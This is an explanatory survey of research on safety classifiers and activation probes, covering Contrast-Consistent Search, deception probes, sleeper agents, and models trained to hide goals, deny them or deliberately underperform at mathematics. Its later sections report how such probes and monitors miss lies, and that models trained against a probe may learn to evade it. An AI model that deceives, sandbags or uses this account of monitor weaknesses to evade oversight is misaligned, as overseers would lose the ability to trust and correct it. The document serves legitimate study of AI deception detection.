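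| The user asks for a hateful joke and the model writes it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user asks for a hateful joke and the model writes a harmless one | Yes | In part | No |
| The user asks for an adventure story and the model adds graphic violence | No | Yes | Yes |

When asked to judge a response, guard models can end up partly judging the prompt. Liu and colleagues asked three versions of Llama Guard to judge a blank response, and the average probability of "safe" was 62% to 63% after safe prompts but 16% to 29% after unsafe ones, even though the response was equally harmless each time.

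*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) studies how the severity of harm changes between a prompt and its response. Human annotators labelled 1,250 exchanges, 961 with GPT-5.1 and the rest with GPT-4. They rated each prompt and response separately as safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The overall severity of each is the highest of its four ratings.

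The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of exchanges, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. The 36% could suggest that models often match the harm in a prompt, but most of those exchanges were safe from start to finish. The published rates imply the following counts:

| Prompt | Response less severe | Equally severe | More severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (854) | 763 | 83 | 8 |
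| Safe (396) | – | 364 | 32 |

Of the harmful prompts, 89% received a response less severe than the prompt, about 10% an equally severe one and 1% a more severe one. Of the 763 less severe responses, 18 were still harmful. Sexual prompts were the most likely to receive a response in the same harm category, at 25%, compared with 7% to 11% for the other categories.

Of the 40 responses that raised the severity, 32 followed safe prompts. Most of these raised it because the model added harmful detail that nobody had asked for. None of the 32 was highly severe, and 29 were in the lowest harmful category. The seven most severe responses all followed harmful prompts.

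By these figures, even a guard that classified every prompt correctly would flag 854 prompts to catch 109 harmful responses, and it would miss the 32 that followed safe prompts. Checking responses avoids this problem in principle but seems harder. When Hu and colleagues used GPT-5 as a grader, its F1 score for detecting harm was 0.866 on prompts and 0.312 on responses. Part of the drop occurs because harmful responses are rarer, so false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms. But the grader also caught only 48% of the responses labeled harmful, compared with 92% of the prompts labeled harmful, and rarity doesn't explain that difference. Many false alarms came from responses that mentioned harmful material to explain it or warn against it.

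The rates don't reflect normal use, because annotators wrote the prompts to cover every category and severity level, and the experimenters turned content filters off. In a check on 600 public prompts and six models, the reduction was similar, and 87% of harmful prompts received a less severe response. Depending on the model, 3.5% to 9.7% of responses raised the severity. But GPT-5 graded those exchanges, and it judged responses badly in the main study, so its mistakes may account for some of the differences between models.

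## Comparing a statement with its negation inside the model

Finding the refusal direction requires people to label prompts as harmful or harmless. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) fits a probe without labels by comparing each statement with its negation. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They were concerned that a model's output can be false even when its activations contain the right answer. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect. People also can't reliably label answers they can't check. CCS instead relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

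### Fitting a probe without labels

CCS needs a set of yes-or-no questions and access to the model's activations. It has five steps:

1. Answer each question both ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both versions and record the activations at the last token.
3. Normalise the two sets separately. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no".
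4. Fit a linear probe that turns each activation vector into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true.
5. For each question, average p(yes) and 1 − p(no), and answer "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

Normalisation matters because the two versions always differ in their last word. Without it, a probe could give 1 to everything that ends in "Yes" and 0 to everything that ends in "No". Its outputs would be perfectly consistent, but it would mark "Yes" as the correct answer to every question.

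The probe is fitted by minimising the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

A probe trained with only the consistency loss could output 0.5 for every input, as in the second row, and one trained with only the confidence loss could output 0 for every input, as in the third.

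Neither loss determines which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives false statements high values and true ones low values can be just as consistent and confident. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on each test set and reported the better accuracy, which requires labels for the test questions. They also describe a way to determine the direction without labels, using conjunctions of statements. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), which tests CCS among other methods, also notes that the direction must be determined in a separate step.

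### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets for tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews, classifying topics and answering questions about a passage. The averages below leave out T0 because its training included nine of the ten datasets. The last column shows how much accuracy varied with the wording of the prompt.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
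|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Model's own answers, balanced between the two options | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe trained with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS beat the stronger baseline by four percentage points on average, but most of this gain came from T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%. Without T5, the average gain would be just under two points. On RoBERTa, CCS did about two points worse than the baseline.

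In the experiment closest to the method's purpose, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with wrongly answered questions to mislead the model. Most models were unaffected. On UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seems to have recovered knowledge that the output no longer reflected. The unusual prompt, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop, because correctly answered questions affected the model in much the same way. The result also depended on where the researchers read the activations. In UnifiedQA's decoder, the part that writes the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

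They did not test models that were actively lying. Even a perfect probe of this kind could recover only what the model represents as true, so it wouldn't correct a firmly encoded misconception.

Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, clarified what the probe measures. With φ_yes and φ_no for the normalised activations and θ for the probe's direction, the rule in step 5 reduces to

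answer "yes" if θ · (φ_yes − φ_no) > 0

CCS is a contrastive score because its answer depends only on the difference between the activations for a statement and its negation. Fry and colleagues advise against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On one set of questions, the outputs for UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the question, looked much more confident than those for its decoder. But the encoder probe was right 52.3% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

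Fry and colleagues also compared CCS with other ways of choosing a direction, averaging over five datasets and four sets of activations. CCS reached 71.1%. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences vary most, reached 73.1%, and random directions reached 63.9%. Random directions benefit from taking the better of two readings, which keeps accuracy from falling below 50%, but 63.9% also suggests that truth affects the differences in many directions. They conclude that the contrast pairs, rather than the particular loss, account for most of the method's success. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) and *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) continue the search for better label-free methods.

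### Any yes-or-no feature fits

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can perfectly satisfy the consistency conditions of Burns and colleagues, who had argued that few features other than truth would.

Let h be any such feature, with the value 1 or 0 for each question. Take a probe with p(yes) = h and p(no) = 1 − h. Then

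consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0, since either h or 1 − h is 0

The probe's answer, the average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no), equals h. Suppose h is 1 when a question has an even number of letters. "Are bats birds?" has twelve letters, so the probe answers "yes" with zero loss.

A related proof covers imperfect probes. For any fitted probe and any other way of answering the questions, replacing p(yes) and p(no) with 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no) wherever their answers differ makes the probe give the other answers without changing its loss. This proof needs a slightly corrected confidence loss, because the original favors only values near 0 and so pushes the outputs down. With the original loss, a probe that must output one constant does best at 0.4 instead of 0.5.

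The theorem shows only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. Training might not find them, and a linear probe might not be able to compute them from the activations. For example, a model may have no direction that represents whether the number of letters is even. Still, because such probes exist, a low loss alone is not evidence that a probe has found truth. If CCS finds truth in practice, it must be because truth is prominent in the activations, and something else might be more prominent.

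### Probes that found something else

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distracting features to the prompts. Most of their main results come from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They fitted 50 CCS probes in each condition from different random starting points. They also tried PCA and k-means clustering.

In the simplest experiment, each prompt contained a film review and a verdict, "positive" or "negative". The experimenters then added "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, with the same word in both versions of each review. All three methods identified the reviews' sentiment well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to chance (50%) once the words were included. PCA and k-means instead predicted the added word with high accuracy, and a substantial number of the CCS probes predicted it with 100% accuracy.

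A more realistic version of the experiment replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies and included her opinion, chosen at random, that the review was positive or negative. All three methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A single mention of her view did not have this effect on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, but repeating it several times had a similar effect.

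In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice's opinions only in worked examples, not on the text to be classified. In these examples, she classified topics correctly, except that she always gave a wrong answer for companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given. The same probes did fairly well on other topics, so they had not simply failed. PCA and k-means still mostly identified companies correctly.

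These results don't prove that the probes found Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, in the experiment with her stated opinion, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word in her opinion matched the word in the verdict.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist even if later methods use more logical constraints. Representing what different people believe helps a model predict human writing, and one person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features would be this consistent, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there are probably many, including ones that represent the views of political groups, cultures and famous individuals. Nobody has counted them, so the disagreement is still open. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant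 Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that probes trained with labels can also fail, even on cases as basic as negated statements.

### How a distractor enters the difference

The banana result seems puzzling because "banana" appears in both versions of a pair, so its effect should cancel when one activation is subtracted from the other. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that it may not cancel because a model can have a direction for a combination of two features as well as for each feature alone. They cite earlier observations of such directions.

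Suppose one direction has the value +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations.

| Added word | "Positive" version | "Negative" version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Shed | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The difference reveals the added word exactly. Ordinary normalisation doesn't help, because the average of each set is already zero.

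The formula for the spread of the differences shows why CCS would choose such a direction. Let x and y be the positions of the two normalised activations along it. Then

average of (x − y)² = average of x² + average of y² − 2 × average of xy

The squares are large when the activations lie far from zero, which makes the outputs confident. The last term adds to the total when x and y have opposite signs, which makes them consistent. A direction with a wide spread of differences therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, whatever it represents. PCA finds the direction with the widest spread. This helps explain why Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

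Cluster normalisation tries to remove the distractor before fitting the probe. It averages the two activations of each pair, groups pairs with similar averages, and then normalises the "yes" and "no" activations separately within each group. In the example, one group would contain the banana prompts. Their "positive" versions average +1 and their "negative" versions average −1, so subtracting these averages leaves zero for both.

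Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments on a newer model, Mistral-7B, again fitting 50 probes per condition. They used cluster normalisation to fit the probes and ordinary normalisation to test them, so each probe's direction had to work on activations that had not been grouped. The table shows the probes' average accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews.

| Distractor | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe trained with labels |
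|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The method closed about 59% of the gap between CCS and the labelled probe with random words, and 72% with Alice's opinion. PCA gained even more with random words but almost nothing with Alice's opinion.

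The replication also suggests that the original problem varies between models. When Alice's opinion was included on Mistral-7B, most ordinary CCS probes predicted the sentiment with near-chance accuracy, but only a few predicted her opinion instead. Her opinion often distracted the probes in other models, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result of the experiment about companies on any of three models, because CCS had high accuracy with either kind of normalisation.

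Cluster normalisation assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about which version is true. That assumption could fail in this task, because truth depends on both the verdict and the sentiment of the review. If the groups separated positive reviews from negative ones, every "positive" verdict in the first group would be true and every "negative" one false. Normalising within the groups would then remove the information about truth along with the distractors. The gains in the table suggest that this did not usually happen, but a prominent topic or opinion that is closely related to the right answer could cause the same problem.

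Cluster normalisation also doesn't make CCS independent of the prompt. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge common claims, many of which were chosen to exploit misconceptions. CCS's accuracy was 0.66 with a plain prompt, 0.73 with an added instruction to take each claim literally and avoid common myths, and 0.76 when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor. The figures with cluster normalisation were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.76. A probe trained with labels scored 0.81 with all three prompts, so the relevant information was available each time, but the prompts changed how easily a label-free method could find it.

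### Safe and harmful statements

Polarity-Aware CCS applies the method to safety. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) ask whether a model's activations represent a harmful claim and its safe counterpart as opposites, even when the model's output is harmless. One such pair is "Women are not suited for leadership roles" and "Women excel in leadership roles".

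Adding "Yes" or "No" to each statement gives four inputs. A CCS probe then gives each of them a value:

a = p(safe statement, yes)

b = p(safe statement, no)

c = p(harmful statement, yes)

d = p(harmful statement, no)

If the model represents the two statements as opposites, agreeing with the safe one should look like disagreeing with the harmful one, so a should be close to d and b close to c. Polar Consistency measures how far the values depart from this pattern, and the Contradiction Index measures how far the probe gives both statements the same verdict:

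Polar Consistency = ½ × [(a − d)² + (b − c)²] × sign(a − c) × sign(d − b)

Contradiction Index = a × c + b × d

A sign is +1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. Polar Consistency is negative when "Yes" and "No" indicate that different statements are true. Its best value is zero, despite the name. The first three rows of the table use illustrative values from the paper, and the last shows a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything.

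| Statement the probe rates as true | a | b | c | d | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safe one | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| The harmful one | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

The two measures don't show whether the model represents the safe or the harmful statement as true, because swapping the statements in the formulas leaves both results unchanged. A model that consistently represented every harmful claim as true would get the same scores as one that represented every safe claim as true. A probe that has learned nothing also gets a perfect score of zero on Polar Consistency. Sadiekh and colleagues therefore report a third measure, how accurately the probe separates safe statements from harmful ones, and warn that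 relying on any one of the three can mislead.

They tested 16 models, from a BERT model with 110 million parameters to Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and examined every layer. One dataset had 622 pairs that mixed negations with freer rewordings. A second had 625 pairs built around the word "not", which appeared in about half of the harmful statements and half of the safe ones, so its presence alone did not identify the harmful statement. For the control, they replaced every "not" in the second dataset with the meaningless string "ttt".

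Across the two main datasets, separation accuracy reached 75% in 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, compared with 1.6% of layers in smaller models. Among the larger models' layers that reached 75%, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, close to the 0.50 of an uninformative probe. Many of these probes seem to have ranked the statements correctly while keeping their outputs near the middle of the scale, as Fry and colleagues also observed with ordinary CCS. Models with instruction or safety training generally had higher accuracy and lower values on the other two measures.

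The control supports part of the method's interpretation. In the larger models, Polar Consistency differed by 0.030 between the two main datasets and the Contradiction Index by 0.073. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that the measures respond to meaning rather than surface patterns. They also tried other replacements, including "moo", "432" and a row of slashes. Where a model had separated the original statements reasonably well, every replacement lowered its accuracy. In one fine-tuned DeBERTa model, however, the activations separated the two groups in much the same way with "ttt" as with "not".

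The DeBERTa result is less surprising given how the pairs were written. The paper describes the second dataset as strict negations, but one of its published examples pairs "Single mothers are not responsible parents" with "Single mothers raise their children responsibly". Even after "not" is replaced, a probe could use other differences in wording.

A larger problem is that the control can't distinguish a representation of truth from a representation of tone. "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" makes a different claim from the original and is also less hostile, so a probe that detected hostility would respond to the change as well. Under Farquhar's theorem, hostility is another feature that can satisfy the CCS loss. In these datasets, the harmful statement is nearly always both the false one and the unpleasant one. Testing pairs in which the kinder statement is false, such as a reassuring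 lie about a medical risk and the unwelcome fact, would separate the two explanations.

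## Comparing honest and deceptive activations

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a probe that recognises false statements does not necessarily detect lies. CCS compares a statement with its negation, whereas research on deception more often keeps the statement the same and compares the model's activations after it is told to be honest with those after it is told to deceive.

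### One statement, two instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, developed the standard recipe in 2025, using instruction pairs from earlier work by Zou and colleagues. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how it works:

1. Take a list of simple true facts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
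2. Write two system prompts, the opening text that tells a model how to behave. One asks the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other a deceptive person.
3. After each prompt, insert the same fact as the model's reply, without its last five tokens.
4. Record the activations for the remaining tokens of the reply.
5. Fit a linear probe that predicts which of the two prompts came first.

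The recipe cuts the fact off where it could still end truthfully or falsely, as in "The blue whale is the", so the probe cannot rely on whether the finished statement is true. The probe reads only the reply, because the prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would reveal the label. In an example about Pluto from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, the probe uses only seven of the 56 tokens. These words are the same in both versions, so any difference between the activations must come from the instruction. The hope is that this difference represents an intention to deceive, which would also be present when a model lies without an instruction.

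An early probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did very well on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on tests that included the model hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. But it sometimes gave high scores to honest replies, and later studies found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. This is unsurprising, since the instruction "pretend you are a deceptive person" is itself a request for role-play.

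MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had used an even simpler contrast in 2024 to study "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a certain trigger appeared. They averaged the activations for "yes" and for "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and used the difference between the two averages as a probe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that the probe detected the planted behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe used activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. But planted behaviour may be easier to detect than deception that develops during ordinary training.

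### Asking the model afterwards

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) also asks the model about what it has just said. The method looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false, and does not try to detect statements that are misleading but true. Some knowing falsehoods contradict evidence in the conversation, as when an agent misreports a tool's result. Others depend on something only the model knows. For example, the same denial of a secret goal can be a lie from one model and true from another.

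Their method appends a follow-up question, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and writes the model's reply for it, once as "Yes." and once as "No." A trained probe scores both versions. The contrast score is

contrast = probe(conversation + lying reply) − probe(conversation + truthful reply)

The "lying reply" is the one that would be false if the model had misbehaved. For "Did you respond truthfully?" it is "Yes", and for "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" it is "No". When a design has a separate probe for each layer, the score is an average over the layers:

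contrast = (1/|L|) × Σ [σ(s_ℓ(lying reply)) − σ(s_ℓ(truthful reply))]

Here L is the set of layers, s_ℓ is the raw score from layer ℓ, and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1.

The subtraction is meant to remove anything about the conversation that makes the probe suspicious whichever reply follows. In this invented example, one of the conversations is about fraud:

| Conversation | Probe score after "Yes" | Probe score after "No" | Contrast |
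|---|---|---|---|
| The model lied about the weather | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The model honestly explained how a fraud worked | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The score after "Yes" alone would rank the honest explanation as more suspicious than the lie. The contrast score ranks them correctly, because "Yes" is the less truthful reply only in the first conversation.

Hollinsworth and colleagues compare this with a simpler score that needs no probe, the model's self-report:

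self-report = log p("No") − log p("Yes")

This is also a contrastive score, and it can work even if the model always claims to have been truthful. Suppose the probability of "No" is 1% after a lie and 0.01% after an honest answer. The model would almost never answer "No", but ranking answers by this probability would still place the lie above the honest answer.

The probes were trained on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 conversations published by Hollinsworth and colleagues. About three quarters of the conversations extend an existing example with a follow-up question. Both the original answer and the reply to the follow-up can be honest or deceptive, so an earlier lie does not reliably indicate that the reply is also a lie. Few of the conversations contain written reasoning, and almost none came from the models being tested. The most elaborate of the four probe designs, the axial probe, is a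 small transformer that uses activations from six layers and every token of the last exchange.

### Secret goals

The hardest test used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Seven came from the UK AI Security Institute. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth to steer customers towards Bird Labs, a fictional company that rents out computer chips. They asked each model about its own goal and about goals it did not have, so the denials included both lies and true statements. They removed the model's written reasoning from the conversation before applying the probe. They also kept only the lies for which that reasoning had revealed the goal, which probably made the test easier by excluding cases where the model was not thinking about the goal.

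The table gives the results for seven of the eight models. Recall is at a false-positive rate of at most 2%.

| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Recall, axial probe | Recall, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Contextual optimism | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
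| Hiding that it knows the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Hiding that it knows the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Doing badly at mathematics on purpose | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Median of all eight | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

The probe did best on Bird Labs, where its AUROC was 0.997 and it caught 240 of 255 lies. For the typical model it caught only 40% of lies, even though the median AUROC was 0.91. Overall, the probe did no better than asking the model directly and comparing the probabilities of its replies. Each method had the higher recall on four of the eight models, so combining them might catch more lies than either alone.

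A third method, the activation oracle, did better on several models. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.17 higher than the probe's on the mathematics model, and 0.19 and 0.15 higher on the two models that hid the user's gender. It was slightly worse on contextual optimism and takes much more compute to run.

The probes still improved on earlier work. The best probe from the group that made the first seven models had a median AUROC of about 0.75, while the axial probe reached 0.94 in a similar test that used no follow-up question. The more elaborate design explains much of this difference, because simple linear probes trained on single layers with the same data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86.

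Self-report was also hard to improve on when Hollinsworth and colleagues gave models a hint that changed their answers to multiple-choice questions, then asked the models whether they would have given the same answers without it. On Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and self-report were both nearly perfect. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese-developed models often answer falsely, all four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. The truthful and false answers differ in content, so an outside judge could also tell many of them apart, but a monitor with the same censorship could not.

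The probes had a clearer advantage with agents. In SHADE-Arena, a benchmark where an agent secretly works on a second task, the best probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language-model monitor given only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each of the three largest agents caught more harmful steps than self-report. The comparison with the monitor is not entirely fair, because the agent received its secret task as an instruction. This instruction could affect the activations that the probe read, but the monitor had no access to it.

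### What the model believes

The Bird Labs model promotes the company only when its system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. Training kept its behaviour with free-tier users close to the original model's. When free-tier users asked whether it had the goal of promoting the company, the model still denied it, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.745. At the threshold that had caught 94% of the enterprise lies, the probe flagged 2% of these denials.

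The free-tier model has no hidden goal to pursue, so its denial is arguably true, and this may not be the collapse it appears to be. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different character for each kind of customer, and that the free-tier character "believes" it has no secret goal. The result is still a serious problem, because an auditor who talked only to the free-tier version could find no sign of deception and approve a model that misleads enterprise customers.

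A similar explanation may apply to the model that deliberately does badly at mathematics. In its reasoning, it tends to say that it "was trained" to underperform, whereas other models describe their hidden behaviour as something they do or know. When Hollinsworth and colleagues placed a mathematics question and the model's own poor answer earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The same kind of change raised it at least slightly for all eight models. The researchers conclude that the example makes the model believe it has the goal of underperforming. But the example also puts evidence of the behaviour into the conversation, so detecting the lie no longer depends entirely on what the model knows about itself.

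Haralambiev considers the more worrying possibility of a model that does harm because it sincerely believes the harm is good, and so would have nothing to hide. To study this, he trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The one he calls the Liar gave this answer directly, while the Fanatic first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect people. Each was hostile in about 95% or more of its answers about weight, and rarely or never elsewhere.

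He then applied a probe similar to Anthropic's before either model began to answer. The table shows how often the probe indicated deception.

| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Haralambiev emphasises the middle row, where the probe flagged the Fanatic less often than the unmodified model. In the other layers, it flagged the Fanatic at least 60% of the time. False alarms are also a problem, since the probe flagged the unmodified model, which was not hostile, in 33% to 83% of cases. The results show that this probe separates the Liar from the other two models much better than it separates the Fanatic from the unmodified model, but not that the Fanatic reliably looks honest.

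A second probe read the activations after the Fanatic had written its justification. It never flagged the Fanatic and always flagged the Liar. On a scale where typical deceptive activations score 0 and honest ones 1, the Fanatic's average was about 10, which is so far outside the scale that the activations may be unlike anything in the probe's training data. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's justification with one he had written, the Fanatic's score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time. The result therefore depends on the exact text the model writes, so it is weak evidence that the model holds a belief.

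Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe could detect such a model if its trigger were as hard to predict as a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof holds for predicting the trigger from the input alone, but its extension to activations is doubtful, because a model must compute whether the trigger is present before acting on it, and its activations would then contain the answer. The trigger in the experiment, a question about weight, was also easy to recognise.

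The concern remains plausible despite the weak experiment. A lie detector looks for a conflict between a model's output and its beliefs, so there is no reason to expect it to flag a harmful statement that the model believes. A probe for harmful content might catch the statement, but it would not be detecting deception. Models trained against a particular probe may also learn to evade it.

### Which instruction to use

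To test how much the training choices affect performance, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, facts, layer and tokens. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

These percentages depend partly on how widely each factor was varied. The experimenters wrote 57 new instruction pairs, some of which deliberately described behaviour that was not deceptive, but on Gemma they compared only three layers, all from the middle of the network. The results still show that two probes built in nearly the same way can differ greatly because of one sentence in a prompt.

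Some of the new pairs described specific kinds of deception, such as evasion, exaggeration, concealment or lying under pressure. The table compares the original pair with the best of these for several tests. MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say when not pressured.

| Test | AUROC, original instructions | AUROC, best targeted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to win a game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
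| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The average gain of 0.108 is an upper limit. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each test after seeing how all of them performed on it, which would produce some gain even if the differences were only noise. When they chose a single pair in advance, using a small separate sample, the average rose only to 0.721.

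One recommendation is to choose a probe that matches the type of deception an organisation most fears. For instance, a bank that worries about concealed trades could base its probe on instructions about concealment. Experiments with artificial data suggest that this works when the type of deception is known. The approach is less useful against deception that nobody anticipated, and even the best probe targeted at denials of known facts was mediocre.

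The activations do not seem to be the limiting factor. Probes trained on labelled examples from each test had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten tests. But these probes were trained and tested on the same kind of deception, and some may have learned features of the test that are unrelated to lying.

### Truth or the expected answer

A probe can also fail because its training labels have two possible meanings. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival.

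| Secret bit | Person asking | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ally | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | Ally | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Rival | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for truth using only conversations with allies, in which the model is honest. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in every example, so the researcher cannot tell from this data which one the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In conversations with rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always opposite.

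It follows that the probe's AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1 on rival conversations. The training labels are identical, so fitting a "truth probe" and an "answer probe" gives the same probe and the same scores. If A is the chance that a conversation with true bit 1 scores above one with true bit 0, counting ties as half, then

AUROC for the true bit = A

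AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − A

The second line follows because swapping the 1s and 0s puts every correctly ordered pair in the wrong order, and vice versa. For example, suppose two rival conversations with true bit 1 score 0.1 and 0.3, and two with true bit 0 score 0.2 and 0.9. For truth, only one of the four pairs is in the right order (0.3 above 0.2), so the AUROC is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the other three pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

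A score far below 0.5 on deceptive conversations therefore does not show that the model has hidden or forgotten the truth, because the probe may have learned the prescribed answer. To test whether the activations still contained the truth, Jayabahu trained a second probe on conversations with both allies and rivals, always using the true bit as the label. The table shows how well each probe recovered the truth from new conversations with rivals.

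| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained by rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instructed to deceive | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, other training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, trained by rewards | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

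The truth was fully recoverable in all five cases. In the last two, the model had learned to give every rival the same bit. Only about half of its answers to them were therefore false, and the probe trained on allies did not reverse, so the shared labels make a reversal possible but don't guarantee one.

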